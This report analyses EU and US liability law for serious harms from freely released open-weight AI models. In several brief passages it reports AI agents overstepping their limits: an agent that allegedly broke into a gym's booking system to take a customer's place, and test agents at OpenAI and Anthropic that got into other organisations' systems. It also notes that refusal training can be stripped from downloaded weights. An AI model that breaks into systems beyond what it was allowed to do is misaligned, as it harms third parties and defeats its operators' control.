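# Liability gaps for serious harms from freely released capable AI models

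## Freely released models and how the law compensates victims

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the working model. Companies, universities and public bodies publish them free of charge, and anyone who downloads a model can alter it, build it into a product or pass it on. When such a model contributes to a serious injury, the victim's chance of compensation depends on liability law, the rules under which one party must pay for harm to another.

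Some of those rules are more lenient toward free or noncommercial software than toward software that a business sells. The main example is the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 ("the revised Directive"), which applies from December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective software even without proof that they were careless, but it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Victims may then face a liability gap, meaning harm for which the law provides no claim, or no claim that anyone can prove and collect on. The gap matters most for grave harm (death, mass injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or very large property loss).

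### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, describes weights as the parameters that determine how a model prioritises different parts of its input. The weights are stored in a large file, and anyone with that file and enough computing hardware can run the model. Developers usually keep other information about how they built the model private. Mozilla checked sixteen notable releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. An "open-weight" model is therefore not necessarily "open-source", which causes difficulty when a statute uses only the second term.

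Most people use AI through a company's servers rather than by downloading a model. When someone uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company runs the model on its own machines, sends back the answer and keeps the weights. The company can therefore watch how customers use the model, limit or cut off a customer, investigate abuse, improve the safeguards and shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over each downloaded copy.

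A developer can withdraw a model from every user only while it controls the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its Claude models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for every customer in the world. If it had published the weights, it could not have cut off everyone's access, because deleting a download page does not disable the copies on other people's machines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also notes that a developer can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can reverse the release. Its account deserves some credence because one of the two organisations behind it, Z.AI,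 itself publishes some of the most capable open-weight models, the GLM series.

Flaws in freely released models are also harder to repair. A host that finds a dangerous flaw fixes it once for all users. The publisher of weights can only offer a corrected version, and as Tse and colleagues point out, the fix works only where downstream developers install it. If many products use the same base model, the flaw remains in each one that isn't updated.

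The publisher of a freely released model cannot refuse anyone access to it. The weights retain some protection because developers train models to decline harmful requests. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily.

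Victims also lose a source of evidence when a model's weights are freely released. A host can log who asked what, and when, but the developer gets no such record from a model running on a private computer. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) concludes that this makes it difficult to trace malicious activity back to a particular open-weight model.

Developers accept all this because the same lack of control makes open-weight models useful. A hospital can run one without sending patient data to anyone else. Researchers can study its inner workings, and no supplier can change or discontinue the copy someone is using. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf to learn what is wrong with the plant, even without a network connection, because the model runs entirely on the phone.

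### Three routes to grave harm

A model can cause harm in ordinary use even when nobody intends it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian user who left it to an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, to get a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the gym's booking software and took away another customer's place. The harm in this case was minor, but the same conduct by an agent with access to a hospital's medication orders could kill a patient.

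Misuse is different because a person sets out to do harm and uses the model to help. In a 2026 campaign, attackers working in Spanish and English compromised at least 15 organisations while targeting Argentine health care, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises WIRED's reporting on research by the security firm CrowdStrike. The attackers used closed Claude models alongside an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

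Harm can also result from a change someone else made to a model. A modifier (a person who retrains or alters a published model and uses it or passes it on) might remove the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests and post the result, which a stranger then uses to plan an attack. Alger (2026) reports that researchers at the security company ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on the hosting site Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored", and more than 22 million downloads of them in 30 days. These figures don't measure injuries, and some of the users are security researchers. Modifiers can also weaken safeguards without meaning to. Tse and colleagues cite research in which retraining a model on harmless, commonly used data eroded its safety training.

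The routes matter legally because they differ in who stands between the victim and the original developer, meaning the body that trained and published the model. In ordinary use there may be nobody, or only an integrator, meaning a business that built the model into a product or service it supplies. In misuse there is a wrongdoer, and after a modification there is a person whose work the original developer never saw. One case can combine all of these, and the more people it involves, the more easily each can blame another.

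### How capable the models are now

Open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, while the best closed model scored 368. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had a lag of 177 days.

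These figures depend on the date of measurement. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better model. Raschka also acknowledges that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI, a research group, used a different index and found an average lag of four months for the period from January 2026, so the general finding does not depend on a single index.

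Open-weight models are somewhat further behind closed ones in cybersecurity, where much of the worry about grave harm lies. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, found that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI had put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In one AISI test, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, got about as far as a closed model less than seven months older, at an estimated cost of $46 a run. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a good score doesn't prove that the model would get through a well-guarded one. AISI's later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi did about as well as a closed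 model from June 2026 on three new and better-protected networks.

Models that lag the frontier by half a year can still be dangerous. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. Such models may also lack safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI.

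### What harm is on record

The best-documented harm is sexual imagery of children. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, calls open models the "tool of choice" of people who generate such images, because the software runs offline where no one can moderate it. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford told Tech Brew (2024) that a lot of harmful generated content came specifically from open models, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion. The injury to the people in those pictures is severe, but it is mostly not the mass physical or economic harm that defines the grave cases in this report.

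Hacking is the next best candidate. Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, describes attacks on Asian organisations by an attacker who relied on DeepSeek's models. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) cites the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 as saying that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they handed routine work to AI. TeamT5 could not always tell which model the groups had used. In the Argentine campaign, CrowdStrike saw evidence that credentials and medical records had been stolen from at least one victim, which is serious, but Bot Mutiny mentions no death or interrupted treatment.

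Closed models feature at least as heavily in AI-assisted hacking as open ones. The four groups that CrowdStrike studied relied largely on versions of Claude, and Cisco's Talos security team found mostly closed models in AI logs that hackers had left exposed, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). OpenAI's own models carried out the year's best-known AI intrusion, the breach of Hugging Face in July, during a test. Hugging Face then used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help contain it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026).

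None of these accounts traces a death, a mass injury or the failure of critical infrastructure to an open-weight model. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that little had visibly changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3. A wave of critical software vulnerabilities that people named "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being "nervous about it".

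The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, finds that systematic data on AI harms is limited for most risks, including for closed models. Harms from open-weight models can be expected to go undercounted for a further reason, which is that a careful attacker with a downloaded model leaves neither a developer's log nor an open server. CrowdStrike could study its four groups only because all four had left their servers open to the internet, and the Talos logs came to light through a similar mistake. The record therefore supports the claim that grave harm from these models is undocumented, but gives much weaker support to the claim that it has not happened. It also does not show how likely such harm is next year, with better models.

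### Strict liability, negligence and what a victim needs

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for harm even without proof of carelessness. In product law, the victim typically has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. This considerably helps someone injured by an AI model, who cannot see how the laboratory trained it. But strict liability is far from guaranteed, even for commercial models. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts applying current law are unlikely to impose it on AI makers if the courts see AI as socially useful.

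Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The victim has to establish what a reasonable developer would have done and show that this one did less. According to Calo, that means challenging a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards while reasonable practice in AI safety is still unsettled. The developer of an open-weight model could not have monitored the copies, so the victim loses most arguments about monitoring and has to rely on what the developer did before publication. Courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself. Anat Lior of Drexel University gives the example of an autonomous car that runs a red light, where no one needs to inspect the software. Fault is harder to infer when a hacker or someone who modified the system may have contributed to the accident.

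Suppose that an attacker uses an altered open-weight model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The family needs all four of the following, and the claim fails if any one is missing:

1. A rule that applies. If an exemption for free software removes strict liability, the family must find another basis for its claim, most likely negligence.
2. A defendant whom the family can identify. The original developer's name is probably on the download page. The attacker is anonymous, and the modifier may be no more than a username.
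3. Proof of causation. The family has to connect the death to the attack and the attack to this model, though the attacker may have used several models and kept the only logs.
4. Money to collect. A hobbyist who altered the model may be judgment-proof, which means having too few assets, or assets too far out of reach, to pay the damages owed. A developer abroad may have plenty of money and still be hard to collect from.

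## How free release takes a model outside strict product liability

The family in the hospital example first needs a rule that applies. In the EU the natural candidate is the revised Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *On liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2024). Lawyers disputed whether software was a product under the 1985 directive it replaces, according to Januschewsky's guide for small businesses, *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Article 4(1) of the new Directive settles that dispute by listing software among products, and recital 13 gives AI systems as an example. (Recitals come before the binding articles and set out the lawmakers' reasons. Courts use them to interpret the articles.) Software is covered whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Whoever develops it counts as its manufacturer and is strictly liable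 for the damage a defect causes.

Strict liability under the Directive is a good rule for someone injured by AI. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents. If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because the claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system, the court must presume the defect, or its link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. A victim whose case falls outside the Directive loses this help with evidence as well as strict liability.

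### The exemption

Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software if it is developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, an official history of the law, the exclusion was part of the deal Parliament and the Council reached on 14 December 2023. Parliament had also wanted to exempt very small software companies wherever someone else would be liable. The final text keeps those companies liable to victims and only lets them agree with an integrator that it will not recover the compensation from them. The open-source exemption therefore depends on whether the activity is commercial, regardless of the publisher's size.

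The lawmakers give two reasons for the exclusion in recital 14. They did not want to hamper research and innovation, to which open software contributes. They also reason that software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is "by definition not placed on the market", and the Directive covers products on the market.

An open-weight model may not qualify for the Article 2(2) exemption for free and open-source software, since recital 14 describes such software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, study, change and redistribute it. A noncommercial publisher could still avoid liability, because the Directive covers only products that someone has placed on the market or put into service, and the definitions of both terms require a commercial activity. Under Article 11(1)(a), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it did neither. A university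 could use this defence even if its licence were too restrictive to count as open source, so deleting Article 2(2) on its own would change little.

Under recital 26, a free product is still covered if its supply has a business character, as in a sponsoring campaign. Supplying software in exchange for personal data also counts as commercial, unless the publisher uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. But posting software on an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it to the market, and recital 14 treats nonprofit organisations as outside a business context in principle. The most clearly exempt releases are therefore those by universities, nonprofits and private individuals, such as a hobbyist who posts a model after training away its refusals. A company that gives weights away to win customers for its paid services has a much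 weaker case for exemption. Januschewsky, who also develops software, doubts that even a free tool on a firm's own website would be exempt, but is not certain.

### Who can claim, and for which losses

Only natural persons have a right to compensation under the revised Directive. A company, a hospital or a city cannot claim for its own losses. An insurer that has paid an injured person can take over that person's claim, and a representative can sue on behalf of many victims. The Directive also limits the kinds of loss:

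| Loss | Position under the revised Directive |
|---|---|
| Death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Covered, including medical costs and lost income |
| A person's home or car, even if the owner also uses it for work | Covered |
| A power company's turbines or a hospital's servers | Not covered, because their use is purely professional |
| Private files that a faulty AI agent deletes | Covered, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
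| Data used for professional purposes | Not covered |
| Money lost without any injury or damage to property | Not covered |
| Leaked medical records | Not covered, though data-protection law may provide a claim |

Pain and suffering are compensable where national law allows it. Member states may not cap the total a manufacturer owes.

These limits apply to commercial products too. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. If an attack with a commercially supplied model shut down a regional power grid, a patient whose ventilator failed could have a claim. The grid operator could not claim for its ruined equipment, nor could factories claim for their downtime. Two of the four kinds of grave harm, disruption of critical infrastructure and very large loss of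 property, are thus mostly outside the Directive even without the exemption. The exemption matters much more for death and mass injury, because the Directive covers those losses most fully.

### Whether weights are "information"

Recital 13 may provide another exclusion. It states that information is not a product, and it excludes the content of digital files, such as e-books, and "the mere source code of software". If model weights, which are numbers in a file, were information in this sense, even a company that sold them would not be strictly liable for them.

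That reading has some support. A file of weights does nothing until another program loads it. The recital mentions AI systems but not models or weights. The lawmakers also thought it necessary to expressly include "digital manufacturing files", such as a design that tells a 3D printer what to make, but did not do the same for weights.

The case for treating weights as a product is stronger. According to the recital, software can cause damage "through its execution", and running a model means executing a calculation with its weights. An e-book can hurt only a reader who acts on its contents, whereas an agent's weights determine what a machine does. In this respect they resemble the manufacturing file, which counts as a product because it contains the functional information that controls a machine.

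A developer might instead argue that the model's output is information. Bertuzzi (2024), in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, expects AI companies to try this, relying on the EU Court of Justice's *Krone* judgment. But that case concerned a newspaper, which is a much simpler product and was not a component of something else. The argument would be most plausible for a chatbot that gives a user fatal advice, and least plausible for an agent that changes a patient's medication order by itself. No court has ruled on either version under the revised Directive, which does not apply to any product until 9 December 2026.

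An integrator would gain little by arguing that the weights are information. The Directive defines a component as any item, "whether tangible or intangible", built into a product, and the product's maker is liable for defects in its components.

### When an integrator is liable

Suppose a university releases a medical model for free and a company builds it into an app that checks prescriptions. The model misreads a dose and a patient is injured. Under recital 15 of the revised Directive, the patient can hold the company liable for the defect in the free model, but not the university, because it never placed the model on the market. The patient does not have to show which part of the app was defective. If the university had supplied the model commercially, the patient could have sued both. In Bertuzzi's example, a car hits someone because of a faulty AI component, and the model's developer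 is liable alongside the carmaker unless the model was free and open-source software supplied noncommercially.

The company also cannot recover its payment from the university under the Directive. Article 14 lets a business that has compensated a victim pursue other businesses only if they are liable under the Directive, and the university is not. An integrator that chooses a free model therefore carries the whole risk of defects it did not create. Its most important defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time, but member states may remove that defence for particular types of product.

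A business can become a manufacturer without selling software. The definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and "putting into service" covers the product's first use in the course of a commercial activity. A private clinic that builds its own diagnostic tool from open weights could be liable on this basis. Januschewsky argues that a tax adviser who only drafts letters with ChatGPT does not become a manufacturer. This is consistent with the definition because the adviser has not developed a product.

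Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. Where product-safety law sets no other test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and if it also increases the risk or creates a new hazard. Removing a model's safety training could well meet this test. But if the modifier releases the result for free as a hobby, the modified model is exempt, as the original was.

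Often there is no integrator. A person may download the weights and run them at home with free tools, and an attacker will not be supplying a product to anyone. The Directive's fallback rules make importers, and sometimes distributors, liable when the manufacturer is abroad or unknown, but they do not cover exempt software, which is outside the whole Directive whoever passes it on.

In the hospital case, the maker of the software that the attacker broke into may still be strictly liable. A product can be defective because of a security vulnerability, and under Article 13 a criminal's part in causing the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The family would have to show that the hospital's software was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. That claim would not concern the AI model, and it would fail if the software was reasonably secure and the attack was unusually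 good.

### The American requirement of commercial distribution

American law reaches a similar result without an express exemption for free software. Product liability is largely decided by state courts, which often draw on the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 1, liability for a defective product falls on those "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products". The victim must therefore show that the model is a product and that the defendant was in the business of distributing it.

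Whether AI models are products is unsettled, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an article by a Yale law professor. Recent rulings have leaned towards treating them as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot built on a large language model as a product, and a Missouri appeals court did the same for the Lyft ride-hailing app. In 2023, a California court declined to treat social media platforms as products, but it allowed negligence claims to continue.

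The business requirement is the greater obstacle for someone harmed by a free release. A distributor can be liable without charging anything, as when a company hands out free samples, because section 20(b) of the Restatement includes those who provide products to promote their use or "some other commercial activity". Ramakrishnan applies this to a teenager who downloads an open-weight model from a repository. The developer has not tested the model properly, and it induces the teenager to self-harm. If the developer released the model for commercial advantage, for instance because a free model increases demand for something else the company sells, product liability arguably applies. If the developer had no such motive, the release is "almost certainly not a commercial distribution" and product liability does not apply.

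That conclusion rests on the wording of the Restatement and on how far courts have extended it. Some states have applied product liability to people who lease or lend goods, but Ramakrishnan observes that the defendants in those cases all had a commercial motive. The conclusion is a scholar's cautious prediction about state courts, which are free to differ. An American victim probably loses less than a European one when product liability doesn't apply. US product liability is strict in name, but courts mainly judge whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against its benefits, which is close to asking whether the developer was careless. Victims can still sue for negligence in both the US and Europe.

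### The hobbyist problem

American courts could remedy this by dropping the commercial requirement and treating every release of weights as a distribution. Ramakrishnan uses another example to show the drawback of doing so. A developer publishes a model without commercial motive. The model's design is defective because it gives the location of nearby tall buildings even to users who have shown clear signs that they are about to kill themselves. A hobbyist downloads the model, builds it into a small application and puts that online for anyone to use, and a user dies.

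American product liability extends to everyone in the chain of distribution, including those who merely pass the product along. If the original developer's release counts as a distribution despite the lack of a commercial motive, then so does the hobbyist's. Holding the developer liable may be plausible, but Ramakrishnan finds it far less plausible to hold the hobbyist liable, and the reasons courts usually give for strict liability support that view. In *Loomis v. Amazon*, a California appeals court listed three: the defendant may be able to make the product safer or put pressure on the manufacturer, may be the only member of the chain whom the victim can reach, and may be able to spread the cost of compensation. The hobbyist has no influence over the model's training and no customers over whom to spread the cost. Only the victim's difficulty in reaching anyone else could justify holding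 the hobbyist liable, and that would depend on where the developer is.

Courts could exempt hobbyists, but Ramakrishnan worries that each exception would make the law less orderly and predictable. This is a good argument against judges extending the existing rule. It is weaker against a statute, because a legislature could impose strict liability on the original developer alone, or only on developers of certain models, and leave the law unchanged for everyone else in the chain.

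European lawmakers would face the same difficulty if they removed the commercial requirement from the revised Directive. A student who put a free model into a free app would become the app's manufacturer and have unlimited liability for the injuries it caused.

### Arguments for and against the exemption

The case for an exemption is strongest for hobbyists. Strict liability makes sense for a business that can insure itself and raise its prices a little to cover the cost of accidents. Volunteers who give software away have no prices to raise, and they might stop if one defect could ruin them. Recital 14 reflects this concern, which is also shared outside industry. In *Product Liability Directive*, written for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Shrishak (2023) welcomed the exemption because developers could contribute to free software "without worrying about liability". Shrishak also called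 the Directive a lost opportunity, mainly because victims still have to prove the defect and its link to the damage. The support for the exemption carries some weight because it comes from an organisation that otherwise wanted more protection for victims. But the statement deals with free software in general, and does not discuss a model that could help someone attack a hospital.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had taken the opposite position two weeks earlier. Fernandez (2023), in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*, urged lawmakers to include noncommercial open-source systems in a separate law on AI liability, and criticised the exemption in the draft product directive as a worrying precedent. Fernandez objected that "open source" has no agreed meaning for AI, so companies could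 adopt the label to avoid liability and gain an advantage over competitors, and that publishers lose control over safeguards and misuse whether or not the release is commercial.

The final text of the Directive partly answers the objection about labels. Fernandez's example was Meta's Llama 2, which was free to download but regarded by the Institute as commercial. Under the adopted rule, calling such a model open source is not enough to exempt it, and a court would have to look at the business context. The final text does not answer the objection about safeguards. A publisher's commercial aims are some indication of its ability to pay damages and to insure, but not of how dangerous its model is. For ordinary software, commercial aims and danger may be roughly correlated, since the programs most capable of killing people, such as those in cars and medical devices, mostly come from businesses.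 The exemption is harder to defend if a nonprofit or a state-funded laboratory can publish a model that does as much damage as a commercial one.

Fernandez was willing to exempt purely academic research if the researchers did not pass the model to third parties, kept it under strict access controls and submitted to outside audits. These conditions rule out free release, so the exemption would protect none of the models that recital 14 was meant to encourage.

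### The position on 9 December 2026

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. In Germany, the Bundestag voted on the government's bill on 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the law appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. Austria was late. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October, and consultation closed on 12 November, but Januschewsky found no government bill on the parliament's website on 4 December. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private parties, so until Austria legislates, its courts will have to apply its 1988 product liability act.

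National laws will probably keep the exemption. Article 3 forbids member states to adopt stricter or more lenient provisions than the Directive's. The German government says its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), implements the Directive, and Januschewsky tells Austrian readers that a hobby project on GitHub will stay outside the new rules.

A government might still be able to protect victims of free releases through national law. Recital 8 confines the ban to "matters within the scope of this Directive", and exempt software is outside that scope. The Directive also preserves national claims that rest on something other than a product's defectiveness, and recital 9 gives strict liability for operators of genetically modified organisms as an example. A country could argue that either provision permits a special rule for dangerous AI models.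 Nobody has tested this argument, and a developer would challenge it. The Directive also allows, but does not require, member states to set up compensation schemes for victims who find no liable business.

The timing of a release can also leave it outside the new rules, which cover only products placed on the market or put into service after the Directive takes effect. The 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, which was too early for the new rules to apply even if the release was commercial. They would not have covered a noncommercial release at any date. A company that launches a new product containing Kimi in January will be liable for that product under the new rules.

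### The AI Liability Directive and the attempt to revive it

The European Commission had intended a second law to help people whose claims depend on fault. It proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022, the same day as the revised product rules. Under the proposal, national courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a defendant had breached a duty of care, a court could also have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output, unless the defendant showed otherwise. As Fernandez explains, the proposal would not have made anyone strictly liable.

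The proposal would have helped someone harmed by a free release, because it did not expressly exclude open-source systems and because such a person may have only a fault-based claim. If a developer had skipped a legally required safety test, the victim would not have had to prove that the test would have prevented the output, but would still have had to show the breach and connect the output to the injury. Disclosure would have given the victim the developer's testing records, but no records of what an attacker did with a downloaded copy, because the developer has none.

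The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. Shrishak had warned in 2023 that without it, people harmed by AI "could be left in a limbo".

The subject returned in 2026, when several members of the European Parliament spoke publicly about gaps in the law after AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems. In an interview with Jahangir (2026) for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute named the Green Kim van Sparrentak, the Socialist Brando Benifei and the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, maintained at a summit in Dublin that the EU's AI Act was sufficient.

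Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the parties supporting Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split when Parliament debated the matter on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development, and compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

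Kokalari's answer does not solve the victim's problem. The AI Act sets duties for companies and lets regulators fine them, but a fine does not compensate an injured person. The Act also has its own concessions for open-source models. A breach of its safety requirements can help prove a defect under the revised Directive, but only for products that the Directive covers. Parts of the Act are also not yet in force, and Kokalari steered through Parliament the package that delayed a core part of it.

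Of the other side's two proposals, restoring the 2022 text would make it easier for someone harmed by a free release to prove that the original developer was careless, but would leave the exemption from strict liability in place. Van Sparrentak's comparison with phone chargers points towards strict liability, but charger makers sell their products. An act based on that comparison would cover a university or a hobbyist only if its drafters chose to make noncommercial developers liable too.

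## The claims that remain when strict product liability does not apply

Someone harmed by a free model can still sue for negligence, because negligence law does not require commercial supply. Ramakrishnan concludes that US negligence law covers even a noncommercial release of weights, unless a court makes a special exception. The teenager whom a free model induced to self-harm could therefore sue even a developer with no commercial motives.

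The victim has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it broke the duty, and that the breach caused a kind of loss for which courts award damages. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) noted that there was little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models. Several families have sued since then, but the suits Ramakrishnan lists concern chatbots that companies run on their own servers. The first court to hear a case about published weights will have to reason from older decisions about things like drugs, guns and anthrax.

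### Duty of care and the licence

The general rule, in section 7(a) of the Restatement (Third) volume on physical harm, favours the victim. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has to take reasonable care. Publishing a model that could help someone shut down a hospital creates that kind of risk, whether or not the publisher earns anything from it.

Open licences commonly state that the developer supplies the model "as is" and accepts no liability. The licence is an agreement between the developer and whoever downloads the model, and a patient who dies because an attacker shut down a hospital is not a party to it. A contract can sometimes limit the duty of care, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain, but the duty does not come from a contract. The developer owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

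The disclaimer matters more for people who did accept the licence. An integrator that has paid a victim may be unable to recover the money from the developer. A user hurt by their own copy would have to persuade the court not to enforce the clause. This is easier for a child, who can usually cancel a contract. Disclaimers may also discourage people from suing. In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi (2025) lists "sticky license terms" among the reasons open-source software has long escaped tort claims, along with contributors' anonymity and a tradition of not penalising them.

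### Openness and charity

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues against exempting open-source developers from negligence suits. Many people assume such suits are impossible, an idea Choi traces to charitable immunity, a doctrine that once protected charities such as nonprofit hospitals from suits by people they had carelessly injured. American courts and legislatures abandoned most of this doctrine during the twentieth century, and Choi argues that treating open source as immune would revive it. Donated code may be generous and very useful to the public, but ordinary tort law can hold charitable actors liable for the injuries they cause, and public benefit does not remove the reasons for requiring care. Choi also thinks critics of open-source AI have spent too much effort on whether particular models count as open source, since the label should not affect liability.

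Choi's 2025 article makes a similar argument using donated food and blood. At common law, donating something to charity does not change whether the donor is liable. Donors have special protection only where a statute grants it, and that protection is limited.

This history shows that a developer should not defeat a claim merely by proving that it gave the model away. But the developer could still argue that it owed no duty. Charitable immunity depended on who the defendant was, whereas a court can rule that any defendant, including a profitable company, owed no duty because of the consequences of allowing a whole class of claims. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), California's Supreme Court held that employers owe no duty to stop their workers from carrying COVID-19 home to their families. The harm was foreseeable, but the court thought the consequences of liability for the community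 would be too severe.

A judge could say the same about free models. A general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer cannot foresee every misuse, which also makes the risk hard to insure. Much of the benefit goes to people who pay the developer nothing, so a developer that had to pay for all the harm might withhold useful models. California's Supreme Court relied partly on the insurance problem in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), when it refused to hold a component maker whose own product was not defective liable for dangers in other companies' products used with it. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, would confine liability to specific applications and exempt the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers should never be liable for misuse indefensible, but accepts that courts may often need to limit the duty.

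A complete exception is hardest to justify for grave harm. A developer cannot list every misuse of a writing assistant, but it can test for a few lethal ones, as leading companies already do. A court could recognise a duty to guard against those few without making developers liable for every fraudulent email. However, victims of a very large disaster face an additional risk. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, judges sometimes limit liability for large-scale harm because it would be "enormous" or "indeterminate".

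### When a criminal or a modifier comes in between

In the hospital case, the developer will argue that the attacker caused the death. Courts increasingly accept this argument only if the defendant could not have foreseen the crime. Misuse of AI is easy to foresee in general terms, since experts have warned of it for years and many developers acknowledge it. But van der Merwe and colleagues caution that foreseeability is flexible. Courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair, and some have expressly protected gun makers from claims over foreseeable misuse.

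The most helpful precedent for the family is *United States v. Stevens* (2008). Robert Stevens died in the anthrax letter attacks of 2001, and his widow sued the federal government, alleging that the anthrax came from an army laboratory that had failed to secure it. Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. It did not decide whether the laboratory had been careless. Ramakrishnan cites the case as an example of how courts often impose such a duty when a criminal obtains something dangerous from the defendant, at least if the harm is very severe and highly foreseeable.

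Sellers of lawful goods have been much more successful at avoiding liability. Courts have held that a car dealer need not check whether customers have driving licences, even though some customers will foreseeably drive badly. The Restatement's explanation is that selling cars is ordinary, socially accepted conduct, so judges should consider the policy consequences before letting juries decide whether a dealer should have screened its customers. It says the same about gun shops. Similarly, North Carolina's highest court held in *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013) that merely possessing a legal but dangerous object does not make someone automatically liable when another person takes it and commits a crime.

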